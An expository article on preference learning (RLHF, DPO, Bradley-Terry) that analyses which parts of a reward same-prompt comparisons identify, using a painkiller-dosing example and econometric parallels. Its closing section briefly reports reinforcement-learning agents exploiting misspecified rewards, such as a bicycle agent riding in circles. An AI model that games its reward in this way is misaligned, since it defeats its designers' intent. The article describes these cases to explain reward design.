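# What pairwise preference data cannot say about how behavior should vary with context

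## How do comparisons of two responses train a model?

Preference learning methods train language models on judgments of which of two responses is better. A labeler, either a person or another language model, reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Training on many thousands of these picks shifts the model toward the kind of response labelers favor. Researchers first applied the idea to simulated robots and Atari games, then to text summarization, and by 2022 OpenAI had used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of today's chat assistants.

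The two responses in a comparison nearly always answer the same prompt. But developers want a model's behavior to vary with circumstances. For example, an answer that suits a nurse may not suit a ten-year-old. Same-prompt comparisons determine part of how behavior should vary, and more of it with extra assumptions, but they leave some of it undetermined no matter how many a developer collects.

### Prompts, responses and policies

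Pretraining on a very large body of writing first teaches a language model to predict text, so it continues whatever text it receives. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the usual next steps, which practitioners call post-training: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose outcomes a program can check.

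The context x is everything the model conditions its response on, including the user's request, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), earlier turns, images, and stated facts about the user. The prompt is the recorded part of the context. A policy π(y|x) gives the probability of each possible response y in context x. A language model is a policy, and post-training is a search for a better one.

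Suppose someone asks for the maximum dose of a common painkiller, either in a hospital staff tool (context H) or in a children's homework app (context K). The system prompt identifies the context. Response D gives detailed figures, while response C is brief and refers the user to an adult or a pharmacist. A sensible developer wants mostly D in the hospital tool and mostly C in the homework app.

Preference learning uses triples, each made up of a prompt, a preferred response, and a rejected response. A labeler who sees the question in the hospital tool and picks the detailed answer contributes the triple (H, D, C). One who sees it in the homework app and picks the brief answer contributes (K, C, D). Each triple contains only one prompt, so no triple compares the hospital tool with the homework app.

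Labelers often rank more than two responses at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses to each prompt for InstructGPT. A ranking of four contains six comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, all between responses to the same prompt. The training set covered about 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

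### From judgments to a reward

Since labelers disagree, the standard treatment is probabilistic. It posits a reward r(x,y), a number for how good response y is in context x, and assumes that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the reward gap, the difference between the rewards of the two responses in the same context:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ in x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

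Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the reward gap is zero. Equivalently, the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds that a labeler prefers the first response. This assumption is called the Bradley-Terry model, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952.

Let the painkiller example have these rewards:

| Context | r(x,D) | r(x,C) | Reward gap, D minus C | Probability of preferring D |
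|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, hospital staff tool | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| K, children's homework app | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |

Response C earns the same reward in both contexts. Response D earns a high reward with a nurse but a fairly low one with a child, so D is the best response for the nurse and C is the best for the child.

Nobody observes these rewards. A developer estimates them with a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Training minimizes the following loss, averaged over the triples, where y₊ is the preferred response and y₋ the rejected one:

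−log σ(r(x,y₊) − r(x,y₋))

On the hospital prompt, 88 percent of judgments favor D. A reward model that gives D and C equal scores has an average loss of 0.69. Widening the gap in D's favor lowers the loss on most triples but raises it on the 12 percent in which the labeler picked C. The average loss is lowest, at 0.37, when the gap is about 2, and it rises to 0.50 at a gap of 4. The loss has a minimum at a finite gap because some labelers picked C. If everyone had chosen D, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, and only the limits of training would stop the gap from growing.

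Real reward models are noisier than this. In a cross-validation experiment, Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models that predicted the choices of the labelers who supplied the training data 72 percent of the time, and those of other labelers 70 percent of the time. The labelers agreed with one another at close to the same rate, so the errors may be due as much to disagreement among labelers as to the models.

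### From a reward to a policy

The next step turns the reward into behavior. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left alone, this process would drive the policy toward whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore add a penalty for straying from a reference policy π₀, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The policy that they look for maximizes

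average of r(x,y) − β · KL(π, π₀)

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] under π. It measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero only when the two coincide. The positive number β sets the price of straying.

This problem has an exact solution:

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

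The optimal policy π\* multiplies each reference probability by exp(r(x,y)/β) and divides by Z(x), the sum of those products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Writing r(x,y) as β log exp(r(x,y)/β) and collecting terms turns the objective within one context into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π, π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is at most zero, with equality only when π equals π\*, so π\* maximizes the objective.

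For two responses, D and C, the log odds of D against C under the optimal policy equal their log odds under the reference policy plus the reward gap divided by β. If the reference policy gives D and C a probability of one half each and β = 1, the optimal policy answers with D 88 percent of the time in the hospital and 27 percent in the homework app.

These match the preference probabilities in the table only because of the values chosen for β and the reference. Halving β makes the policy's choices more lopsided than the labelers', with D at 98 percent in H and 12 percent in K. Doubling it gives 73 and 38 percent. The reference matters as much. If fine-tuning had produced a reference model that gave the detailed answer only 10 percent of the time in the hospital, the optimum at β = 1 would put D at 45 percent there, even with a correct reward. A finished model's behavior in a given context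 therefore depends partly on the training that came before any comparisons.

### Direct preference optimization

RLHF requires a separate reward model and constant sampling from the policy during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both. They solved the formula for the optimal policy for the reward instead:

r(x,y) = β log[π\*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

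The last term is impractical to compute, since Z(x) sums over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the reward gap. What remains is a preference probability written in terms of policies alone, and the reward-model loss turns into a loss on the policy:

−log σ(β log[π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x)])

Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes this loss on the triples, much as one would train any classifier. The policy also serves as a reward model, whose implicit reward for a response is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model.

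In the painkiller example, each (H, D, C) triple pushes the probability of D up and that of C down, and each (H, C, D) triple does the reverse. The strength of each push equals the probability that the current implicit reward assigns to the opposite judgment. At the start, the policy matches the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and every triple pushes with strength 0.5. D gains because most triples favor it. Once D's implicit reward exceeds C's by 2, a triple favoring D pushes with strength 0.12 and one favoring C with strength 0.88. Labelers produce the two kinds of triple in proportions 0.88 and 0.12, so the pushes balance and the policy stops changing. If the reference gives C and D equally often and β = 1, this happens when the policy gives D 88 percent of the time, which is also where the reward-model route ends.

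The experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. In one experiment, models summarized Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries about 61 percent of the time and those of a model trained by RLHF 57 percent of the time.

In theory, DPO and reinforcement learning against a reward model have the same optimum, so anything that same-prompt comparisons leave undetermined is undetermined for both. In practice they differ, because DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, while reinforcement learning scores the policy's current responses. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, uses reinforcement learning against a reward model for this reason.

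### Comparisons in current post-training

By 2026, comparisons are one of several training signals, and they are not the main one for reasoning and agent work. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program instead of a labeler to check whether the math answer matches or the software tests pass. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) makes this the primary reinforcement-learning stage, then applies RLHF to improve instruction following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. In the follow-up, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the larger model gets both kinds of training, while the smaller one gets supervised fine-tuning and verifiable rewards but no preference stage.

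*Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open family of models trained with supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version was trained on about 2.3 million demonstrations, 200,000 preference pairs for DPO and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

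Labeling is now often automated. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a language model is given the conversation so far and two candidate responses, analyzes the strengths and weaknesses of each, then scores and ranks them. It does this for every pair of responses that the model being trained produces for a prompt. These judgments are faster and cheaper than human ones, but each still concerns a single prompt.

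Rubrics are another way to score open-ended answers. A rubric splits the quality of a response into explicit criteria, which a language-model judge assesses separately before some rule combines them into one number (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026). Written specifications are more general than rubrics. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values and behavior Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and they describe the document as crucial to training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still lists preference selection among the tasks of the company's crowd workers.

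Comparisons can also come from a written specification. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) gives a language model Claude's full constitution, a prompt and several responses, and asks which response is best according to the constitution's principles. Each answer is equivalent to a set of triples with the same prompt, in which the chosen response is preferred to each of the others. Even if the constitution covers children and hospitals in detail, these triples train the policy only on which response is better within a single prompt.

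Comparisons remain in use mainly where no program can check the result. For this reason, *Rufus-Air* uses its learned reward model only for open-ended quality. Deciding how much detail to give about a painkiller, and to whom, is another judgment that a program can't check.

### Identifiability

A quantity is identifiable if, under stated assumptions, unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Identifiability therefore doesn't depend on sample size or on how well a model is trained.

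Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds and we have unlimited judgments between D and C from both contexts. The share of labelers who prefer D in the hospital converges to 0.88. The log odds of 0.88 are 2, so the reward gap in H is identifiable, and the gap of −1 in K is identifiable in the same way. The individual rewards of 3 and 1 are not identifiable, because rewards of 103 and 101 would lead to the same judgments. The two pairs differ only by a prompt offset, a constant added to the reward of every response to one prompt.

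The answer also depends on the assumptions. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, drop the Bradley-Terry model and ask what the triples determine on their own. The triples determine the probability, for each context and each pair of responses compared there, that one beats the other. With only two responses, the Bradley-Terry model adds no restriction, since any probability strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds to some gap. With three, it requires the gaps to add up. If D beats C in the hospital by a gap of 2, and C beats a flat refusal by a gap of 1, then D must beat the refusal by a gap of 3, or 95 percent of the time. If labelers' preferences run in a circle, they break this rule, and no reward can reproduce them.

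Training still produces a reward when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the usual loss selects the Bradley-Terry model whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones in Kullback-Leibler divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. So when the model is wrong, the learned reward depends partly on which comparisons a developer collected.

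Missing data is a separate problem. If every triple came from the hospital tool, the data would contain nothing about the homework app, and we could not identify the gap in K without an assumption linking the two contexts. Collecting triples in the app would fix that. But no number of same-prompt triples would decide between 3 and 103, because each triple only compares responses within a single prompt.

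A model whose only comparisons were the hospital triples would still answer questions in the homework app. It might even give the right answer, a brief one that suggests asking a pharmacist, because pretraining text and fine-tuning demonstrations contain plenty of examples of how adults talk to children about medicine. That answer would come from the earlier training, but a developer who looked only at the model's behavior could easily attribute it to the comparisons.

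## Which parts of a reward do same-prompt comparisons determine?

The painkiller rewards of 3 and 1 in the hospital tool could just as well be 103 and 101, because a constant added to both cancels from the gap. To find out what else cancels, split the reward into three parts:

r(x,y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(x,y)

The prompt offset a(x) adds the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt. The response effect b(y) depends only on the response, so it ranks responses in the same order in every context. The interaction c(x,y) depends on context and response together, and it is the only part that can make the best response differ between contexts.

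Any reward fits this form, so the split assumes nothing about labelers. It does need a convention, since one could move a constant from a to b without changing r. A common choice is to make the response effects average zero, and to make the interactions average zero both within each context and for each response across contexts. The prompt offset is then the average reward in that context. In the painkiller example, this gives:

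| Context and response | r | Prompt offset | Response effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, detailed (D) | 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| H, brief (C) | 1 | 2 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| K, detailed (D) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| K, brief (C) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

Other conventions give different numbers. If the brief answer in the hospital tool is the baseline, both prompt offsets are 1, D has a response effect of 2, and D in the homework app has an interaction of −3. But under every convention, the reward gap in H exceeds the gap in K by 2 − (−1) = 3, a difference that would be zero without an interaction.

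### The prompt offset cancels

Subtracting the rewards of two responses to the same prompt gives:

r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)

= [a(x) + b(y₁) + c(x,y₁)] − [a(x) + b(y₂) + c(x,y₂)]

= [a(x) − a(x)] + [b(y₁) − b(y₂)] + [c(x,y₁) − c(x,y₂)]

= [b(y₁) − b(y₂)] + [c(x,y₁) − c(x,y₂)]

The Bradley-Terry probability is the logistic function of the last line, which doesn't contain a(x). Zhao (2026) states as a proposition in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding any function of the prompt to a reward leaves every preference probability unchanged. The zero level of a reward model is therefore arbitrary for each prompt separately. The offset a(x) also cancels under any other rule that makes the choice depend only on the reward gap, such as always picking the response with the higher reward.

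Now add 10 to both rewards in the homework app:

| Context | r(x,D) | r(x,C) | Reward gap | Probability of preferring D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| K, original | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| K, plus 10 | 10 | 11 | −1 | 0.27 |

The average training loss in K is 0.58 with either set of rewards, so no amount of training data favors one over the other. But the shift reverses the order of some answers from different contexts. The detailed answer in the hospital scores 3 in both sets, while the brief answer in the app scores 1 originally and 11 after the shift. A labeler who compared those two answers would show which order is right, but no same-prompt comparison contains both. Whether the shift does any harm depends on what the developer uses the scores for.

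Each comparison depends only on the sum of the response effect and the interaction, so a developer needs data from several contexts to separate them. The gap is 2 in H and −1 in K. The average of the two gaps, 0.5, is the difference in response effects, and the interaction puts the gap 1.5 above that average in H and 1.5 below it in K. With data from H alone, the gap of 2 could come entirely from the response effect or entirely from the interaction.

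### What labelers' noise adds

How much the comparisons determine about the size of the gap depends on how labelers err. If labelers always pick the response with the higher reward, even unlimited comparisons determine only that D beats C in the hospital and C beats D in the app. Gaps of 2 and −1 would produce the same choices as gaps of 0.01 and −500. Applying a different increasing function to the rewards in each context wouldn't change any choices either. Noiseless comparisons therefore determine the order of the responses within each prompt, but not how far apart their rewards are.

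*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) gives the example of a person who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. These choices don't show which preference is stronger. The paper's method therefore ranks comparisons by outside evidence of strength, such as how quickly the person decided. Because it ranks reward gaps, the method also leaves the prompt offset undetermined when each comparison stays within one prompt.

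The preference order alone can still reveal an interaction between context and response. The response effect ranks D and C the same way in every context, so if the order reverses between the hospital and the app, there must be an interaction. But noiseless choices can't reveal an interaction that only narrows the gap, so that D still wins, but by less.

How often labelers disagree can show how far apart two rewards are. If the Bradley-Terry model holds with the same amount of noise in every prompt, the log odds of the labelers' choices equal the reward gaps. The comparisons then determine the rewards within a prompt up to a single constant added to all of them. Gaps from different prompts also have the same unit, so the hospital gap is twice the app gap. If we assume only that the probability of picking the better response rises with the gap, by some unknown rule common to all prompts, then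 majorities of 88 percent in H and 73 percent in K show that the hospital gap is larger, but not by how much.

The noise may also vary by prompt. Labelers may know more about some subjects than others, or read some prompts more carefully. Let τ(x), a positive number, be the amount of noise in context x:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ in x) = σ([r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)] / τ(x))

Only the ratio of the gap to the noise affects the choices. The 88 percent in the hospital could come from a gap of 2 with τ = 1 or a gap of 8 with τ = 4. Multiplying the noise and every reward in a context by the same positive number changes no probability, so each prompt has a free scale as well as a free offset. The comparisons still determine the ratios of gaps within a prompt. If the gap between D and C is twice the gap between C and a flat refusal, it is twice as large at every scale. But the comparisons no longer determine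 whether the gap in H is larger or smaller than the gap in K.

Economists who model people's choices have the same difficulty. A set of slides titled *Circumventing the problem of the scale* notes that the scale may differ between individuals and between choice contexts. It lists two existing remedies, which are to estimate a separate scale for each of several known groups, or to assume a statistical distribution for the scale. The slides propose a different model, in which utility is a product, U = μVε, of a person's scale μ, a negative systematic part V and noise ε. If ε is positive, taking logarithms gives

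log(−U) = log μ + log(−V) + log ε

The scale is now a constant added to all of one person's options, so it cancels, as a prompt offset does. The choices therefore determine ratios of V without an estimate of μ. This requires assuming that the noise grows in proportion to V, and the scale remains unknown.

### Comparisons as a graph

We can count the free constants with a graph in which each prompt-response pair is a node and an edge joins two nodes if labelers compare them. Under the Bradley-Terry model with common noise, an edge determines the reward gap between its two nodes. A path determines the gap between its endpoints, because the gaps along it add up. If no path connects two nodes, their gap is undetermined. Each connected component therefore has one free constant, and a graph with N nodes in k components determines N − k independent gaps.

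Same-prompt comparisons never connect nodes from different prompts, so each prompt forms at least one component of its own. The painkiller example has four nodes, two edges and two components, so the data determine two gaps among the four rewards. A full ranking of four responses gives six comparisons but determines only three independent gaps. The InstructGPT data covered about 33,000 prompts and left at least one constant free for each. Further comparisons on the same prompts couldn't have removed these constants.

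The responses to a single prompt can also split into several components. Suppose labelers in the hospital compare D with C, and a flat refusal with a joke, but never compare a response from one pair with a response from the other. The data then don't determine whether D beats the refusal. The developer could fix this by collecting comparisons of C with the refusal. But no same-prompt dataset can determine the gap between a response in the hospital and one in the app, because that requires a cross-context comparison.

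Estimating the gaps from a finite dataset requires more than a connected graph. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, use a condition that Ford proved in 1957. For every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group must contain an item that beat an item in the other. Otherwise, either labelers never compared the two groups, or one group never beat the other and its estimated scores fall without limit.

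A prompt with two responses and one judgment fails Ford's condition, because the rejected response never won. If a developer fitted separate rewards to each such prompt, every gap would be infinite. Reward models can still give finite and useful gaps because they share parameters across prompts. The gap a reward model assigns on one prompt therefore comes largely from judgments on other prompts and from pretraining.

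To get a unique set of scores, statisticians usually fix one item's score at zero or make the scores add up to zero. Suppose labelers make 100 comparisons in the hospital tool and the true gap is 2. The estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.31, which is a variance of 0.095. If C is fixed at zero, D's score has all of that variance. If the scores add up to zero, D and C each have a variance of 0.024, for a total half as large. Wu and colleagues prove that, among linear constraints, the sum-to-zero constraint always gives the smallest total variance. With preference data, a developer would need one such constraint for each prompt. These constraints would make the scores unique but add no information about how scores compare across prompts.

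### Features and Fisher information

A reward model computes rewards from features of the prompt and response, rather than storing a separate number for every node. In the simplest version, the reward is linear, r(x,y) = w·φ(x,y), where φ(x,y) is a list of features and w is a list of weights. The reward gap between two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt x is then w·δ, where δ = φ(x,y₁) − φ(x,y₂).

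Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine the weights. Record the outcome of a comparison as 1 if y₁ wins and 0 if it loses, and let p be the probability that it wins. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to w is (outcome − p)δ. The Fisher information is the average of this vector multiplied by its own transpose, which for one comparison is

p(1 − p) δδᵀ

The information matrix is a sum of contributions from independent comparisons. A feature with the same value for both responses has a zero in δ, the difference between their feature vectors. If this happens in every pair, the feature's row and column in the matrix stay at zero no matter how many comparisons labelers make, and any value of its weight fits the data equally well.

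In the painkiller example, use three features: k is 1 in the homework app and 0 in the hospital, d is 1 for the detailed answer and 0 for the brief one, and kd is their product. With a constant of 1, the weights 0, 2 and −3 reproduce the four rewards. The difference between D and C is (0, 1, 0) in the hospital and (0, 1, 1) in the app. One comparison in each context gives this information matrix:

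| | k | d | kd |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| kd | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The row for k is zero, so its weight is not identifiable. Adding 10 to both rewards in the app raises that weight from 0 to 10 without affecting any same-prompt comparison. The weights of d and kd are identifiable because the block of four nonzero entries is invertible. If every comparison came from the hospital, only the entry for d would be nonzero, and the weight of kd would not be identifiable either. If every comparison came from the app, d and kd would always change together, and the data would determine only the sum of their weights, −1.

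A feature of the prompt alone, such as the user's age, is constant within every same-prompt pair, so these comparisons can't determine its separate weight. A feature of the response, such as its language, may be constant only because the model that generated the responses wrote only in English. Pairs with one response in English and one in Spanish would solve that problem.

The graph argument is a special case in which each node has its own feature, and that feature's weight is the node's reward. Suppose we change the rewards by a list of amounts v. The information about this change is the sum of p(1 − p)(vᵢ − vⱼ)² over all comparisons, where i and j are the two nodes compared. The sum is zero exactly when v is constant within every component, as it is when we add 10 to both rewards in the app.

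Neural reward models don't have a separate weight for each prompt's level. Training them to fit the gaps between responses to the same prompt changes shared parameters, which also shifts the prompt levels. These levels may reflect pretraining or the network's architecture, but the comparisons don't constrain them.

Pukdee and colleagues use a related matrix to measure how well training comparisons cover the comparisons that matter at test time. Two reward functions can differ in the reward gap they assign to a comparison. The connectivity degree is the smallest ratio, over all pairs of reward functions, of the mean squared difference in the training comparisons to that in the test comparisons. If two reward functions match on every training gap but differ on some test gap, the connectivity degree is zero. For a single prompt whose responses all matter equally at test time, it is proportional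 to the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison graph's Laplacian matrix. That eigenvalue is positive only if the graph is connected.

They trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. The safety-focused datasets HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF had the lowest connectivity and gave accuracies of 74 and 75 percent. SHP had about 5 and 18 times their connectivity and reached 78 percent, even though its learned gaps were smaller. UltraFeedback's own training pairs had the largest gaps and reached 82 percent, with less connectivity than SHP. Four datasets are too few to separate the effect of coverage from the effects of their other differences. The test comparisons were also same-prompt comparisons, so the accuracies give no information about prompt offsets.

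### The same result in econometrics

Econometricians model how people choose among options such as a car, a bus and a train by giving each option a utility. Utility has no natural level or scale, so the modeler must set both. A commuter's income is the same whichever option the commuter takes, so a separate term for income would raise all three utilities equally and leave the choice unchanged. Choice Modelling Academy's *Day 1 Session 2 D Formulating utility functions* (2025), a set of teaching slides, states that a characteristic of the decision-maker can enter the model only as an interaction. For instance, income can affect the choice by changing how much cost matters, or by making the car more attractive relative to the bus.

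According to Stata's documentation for McFadden's choice model, a standard model of this kind, each characteristic of the chooser has A − 1 coefficients when there are A options, because the model measures the characteristic's effect on each option relative to a baseline option. Income would have two coefficients in the commuting example. The options also have A − 1 intercepts, which represent their relative appeal when all the characteristics are zero.

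The painkiller example has two options, D and C, and the context takes the place of the chooser's characteristic. With C as the baseline option, and the characteristic equal to 0 in the hospital and 1 in the app, the model has an intercept of 2 for D and a coefficient of −3 for D in the app. These equal the weights of d and kd. The model has no coefficient for the app by itself.

Commuters choose among the same few options, so an econometrician can pool data from many people to estimate how income affects whether they drive. Different prompts seldom have the same pair of responses, so a reward model has to learn interactions between prompt and response from features that different responses share, such as length or amount of detail. Its estimates therefore depend more on which features it uses than the econometrician's do.

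### When the Bradley-Terry model is wrong

The reward gap is a meaningful target only if some reward explains the labelers' choices. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward can reproduce the labelers' win probabilities exactly when there is a positive function h such that

odds of y₁ over y₂ in x = h(x,y₁) / h(x,y₂)

The reward is then log h. The odds multiply along a chain of responses, just as the gaps add. Multiplying h by a constant within one context leaves all the odds unchanged, and the log of that constant is the free prompt offset.

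Pukdee and colleagues prove that preference data fit a Bradley-Terry model if, for each prompt, the preferred response is drawn from one distribution, p₊, and the rejected response is drawn independently from another, p₋. The reward in that model is log[p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x)].

Let p₋ give D and C a probability of one half each in both contexts, and let p₊ give D a probability of 0.88 in the hospital and 0.27 in the app. The formula gives D and C rewards of 0.57 and −1.43 in the hospital, and −0.62 and 0.38 in the app. The gaps are still 2 and −1, but the rewards are lower than the original ones by 2.43 in the hospital and 0.62 in the app. These levels follow from the requirement that probabilities add up to one, and labelers influence them only through the gaps. The implicit reward in direct preference optimization is also a log ratio of probabilities. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives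 D and C equally often, the trained policy has these same four implicit rewards.

Some developers create the preferred response by editing the rejected one, which makes the two responses dependent. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley-Terry model may be wrong for such data. The model could still be correct, though, because dependent and independent draws can have the same win probabilities.

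When no reward fits exactly, the best-fitting one depends on how often labelers see each pair. Suppose labelers in the hospital prefer D to C, C to a flat refusal, and the refusal to D, each 70 percent of the time. If they see all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives the three responses equal rewards and predicts 50 percent for every pair. If they compare D with C eight times as often as each of the other pairs, the best fit gives D a reward 0.68 higher than C's and puts the refusal halfway between them. It then predicts that D beats C 66 percent of the time and that C beats the refusal only 42 percent.

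The labelers' preferences are the same in both cases, and only the mix of pairs differs. So a developer who used equal numbers of each pair in the hospital and mostly D against C in the app would get different gaps in the two contexts, even if labelers had identical preferences in both. The reward model would contain an interaction that came entirely from how the developer collected the data.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the general result on synthetic data with 16 contexts, 16 responses and a known target reward between −1 and 1. One dataset followed the Bradley-Terry model. The other included circular preferences, chosen so that the best-fitting reward stayed the same. With 131,072 triples, the learned reward came close to the target, with a root-mean-square error of 0.10 for the Bradley-Terry data and 0.07 for the circular data. The predicted preference probabilities were off by an average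 of 2.8 percentage points for the Bradley-Terry data and 6.6 for the circular data. More triples can't remove all of this last error, because no reward function can fit circular preferences exactly.

### Identifiable components by assumption

The following table applies when some reward explains the choices, the prompt records the whole context, and labelers compare the relevant responses directly in every context. By convention, the response effect and the interaction average to zero.

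| Component | Noiseless choices | Bradley-Terry noise common to all prompts | Bradley-Terry noise that varies by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt offset a(x) | No | No | No |
| Order of the responses to one prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ratio of two reward gaps in one prompt | No | Yes | Yes |
| Size of a reward gap | No | Yes | No |
| Prompt scale | No | Yes | No |
| Response effect b(y) | No | Yes | No |
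| Interaction c(x,y) | Only its presence, if the order differs between contexts | Yes | Only its presence, if the order or the ratios of gaps differ between contexts |

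## When does the undetermined score level of a prompt matter?

In ordinary single-turn training, the undetermined prompt offset a(x) does not affect which policy is best. It matters when a response changes the next context, or when someone uses the scores to compare responses to different prompts.

### Where the offset has no effect

Suppose contexts arrive independently of what the model does, with p(x) the share of context x. The value of a policy π is its average reward:

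V(π) = Σₓ p(x) Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y)

Adding an offset to the reward gives:

Σₓ p(x) Σ_y π(y|x) [r(x,y) + a(x)] = V(π) + Σₓ p(x) a(x)

The offset comes out of the inner sum because the probabilities π(y|x) add up to one in each context. The last term doesn't contain π, so every policy's value changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. This also holds with the Kullback-Leibler penalty used in RLHF, because the penalty doesn't contain the reward.

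Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt have the same optimal policy under this penalty. Their result concerns the best of all possible policies, whereas the argument above compares any two, so it also holds when a developer can reach only some of them. For example, a model that can't read the system prompt must answer the painkiller question the same way in the hospital tool and the homework app. If the two contexts are equally common, the detailed answer D has an average reward of 1.5 and the brief answer C has an average of 1. Adding 10 to both rewards in the app raises the averages to 6.5 and 6, so D still leads by 0.5. The choice between D and C does depend on how common each context is and how large the reward gap is in each.

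An offset can still slow training down. Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the direction of improvement by sampling responses, multiplying each one's reward by the derivative of its log probability, and averaging the products. Suppose a policy gives D and C equally often in the homework app, and its only parameter is the log odds of D. The derivative is 0.5 for D and −0.5 for C. With rewards of 0 for D and 1 for C, the products are 0 and −0.5, which average −0.25. Adding 10 to both rewards changes the products to 5 and −5.5. Their average is still −0.25, but they are 21 times as far apart, which makes the estimate noisier. Subtracting the average reward of several responses to the same prompt removes this extra noise.

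The independence assumption holds when training draws prompts from a fixed list or from recorded conversations in which the model writes only the last reply. It fails when the model's reply affects what the user writes next and the training objective includes the later turns.

### When a response changes the next context

Suppose a general chat assistant, with no system prompt to identify the user, gets the painkiller question. It can give the adult dose or ask who the medicine is for. The user then mentions that it is for a child. The conversation is in context F if the assistant gave the adult dose and in context G if it asked first. The last column of the table subtracts 3 from both rewards in G.

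| Context | Response | Reward | Shifted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First turn | Give the adult dose | 1 | 1 |
| First turn | Ask who it is for | 0 | 0 |
| F | Correct the dose | 1 | 1 |
| F | Repeat the dose | 0 | 0 |
| G | Give the child's dose | 3 | 0 |
| G | Give a general warning | 2 | −1 |

Every reward gap is 1 in both columns, so labelers who judge the rewards of single replies would make the same choices under either. But asking first leads to a total of 3 with the original rewards and 0 with the shifted ones, while answering at once leads to 2 with both. A developer who trained the assistant to maximize the total over both turns would therefore get one that asks first under the original rewards and one that answers at once under the shifted rewards.

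Even an offset that is the same in every context can matter if conversations vary in length. Suppose an assistant can settle a question in one turn with a reward of 2, or in three turns with a reward of 0.5 each. The short conversation has the higher total reward, 2 versus 1.5. If 1 is added to every reward, the long one has the higher total, 4.5 versus 3. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach a goal. If a constant offset turns that loss into a gain of 1 point, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Comparisons between segments of equal length can't detect the offset, because it adds the same amount to both sides.

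### Potential-based shaping

Some changes to the rewards never affect the best plan. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign each state, or context, an arbitrary number Φ(x) called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from context x to context x′, they add

γΦ(x′) − Φ(x)

to its reward, where γ is a discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 1, the potentials of the intermediate contexts cancel when we add up the rewards. If the potential is zero at the end of the conversation, the total changes by −Φ of the opening context, whatever the agent does in between. The best policy therefore stays the same. Ng and colleagues also prove a converse: apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, any other change can make the wrong policy optimal in some environment.

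Klassen's slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrate this with a bicycle that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If each step toward the goal adds 3 points as guidance, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back. Subtracting another 3 points for each step back, as a potential requires, makes the round trip lose 2 points, the same as without guidance. In practice, an agent that Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded for riding toward a goal, with no penalty for riding away, rode in circles around its starting point.

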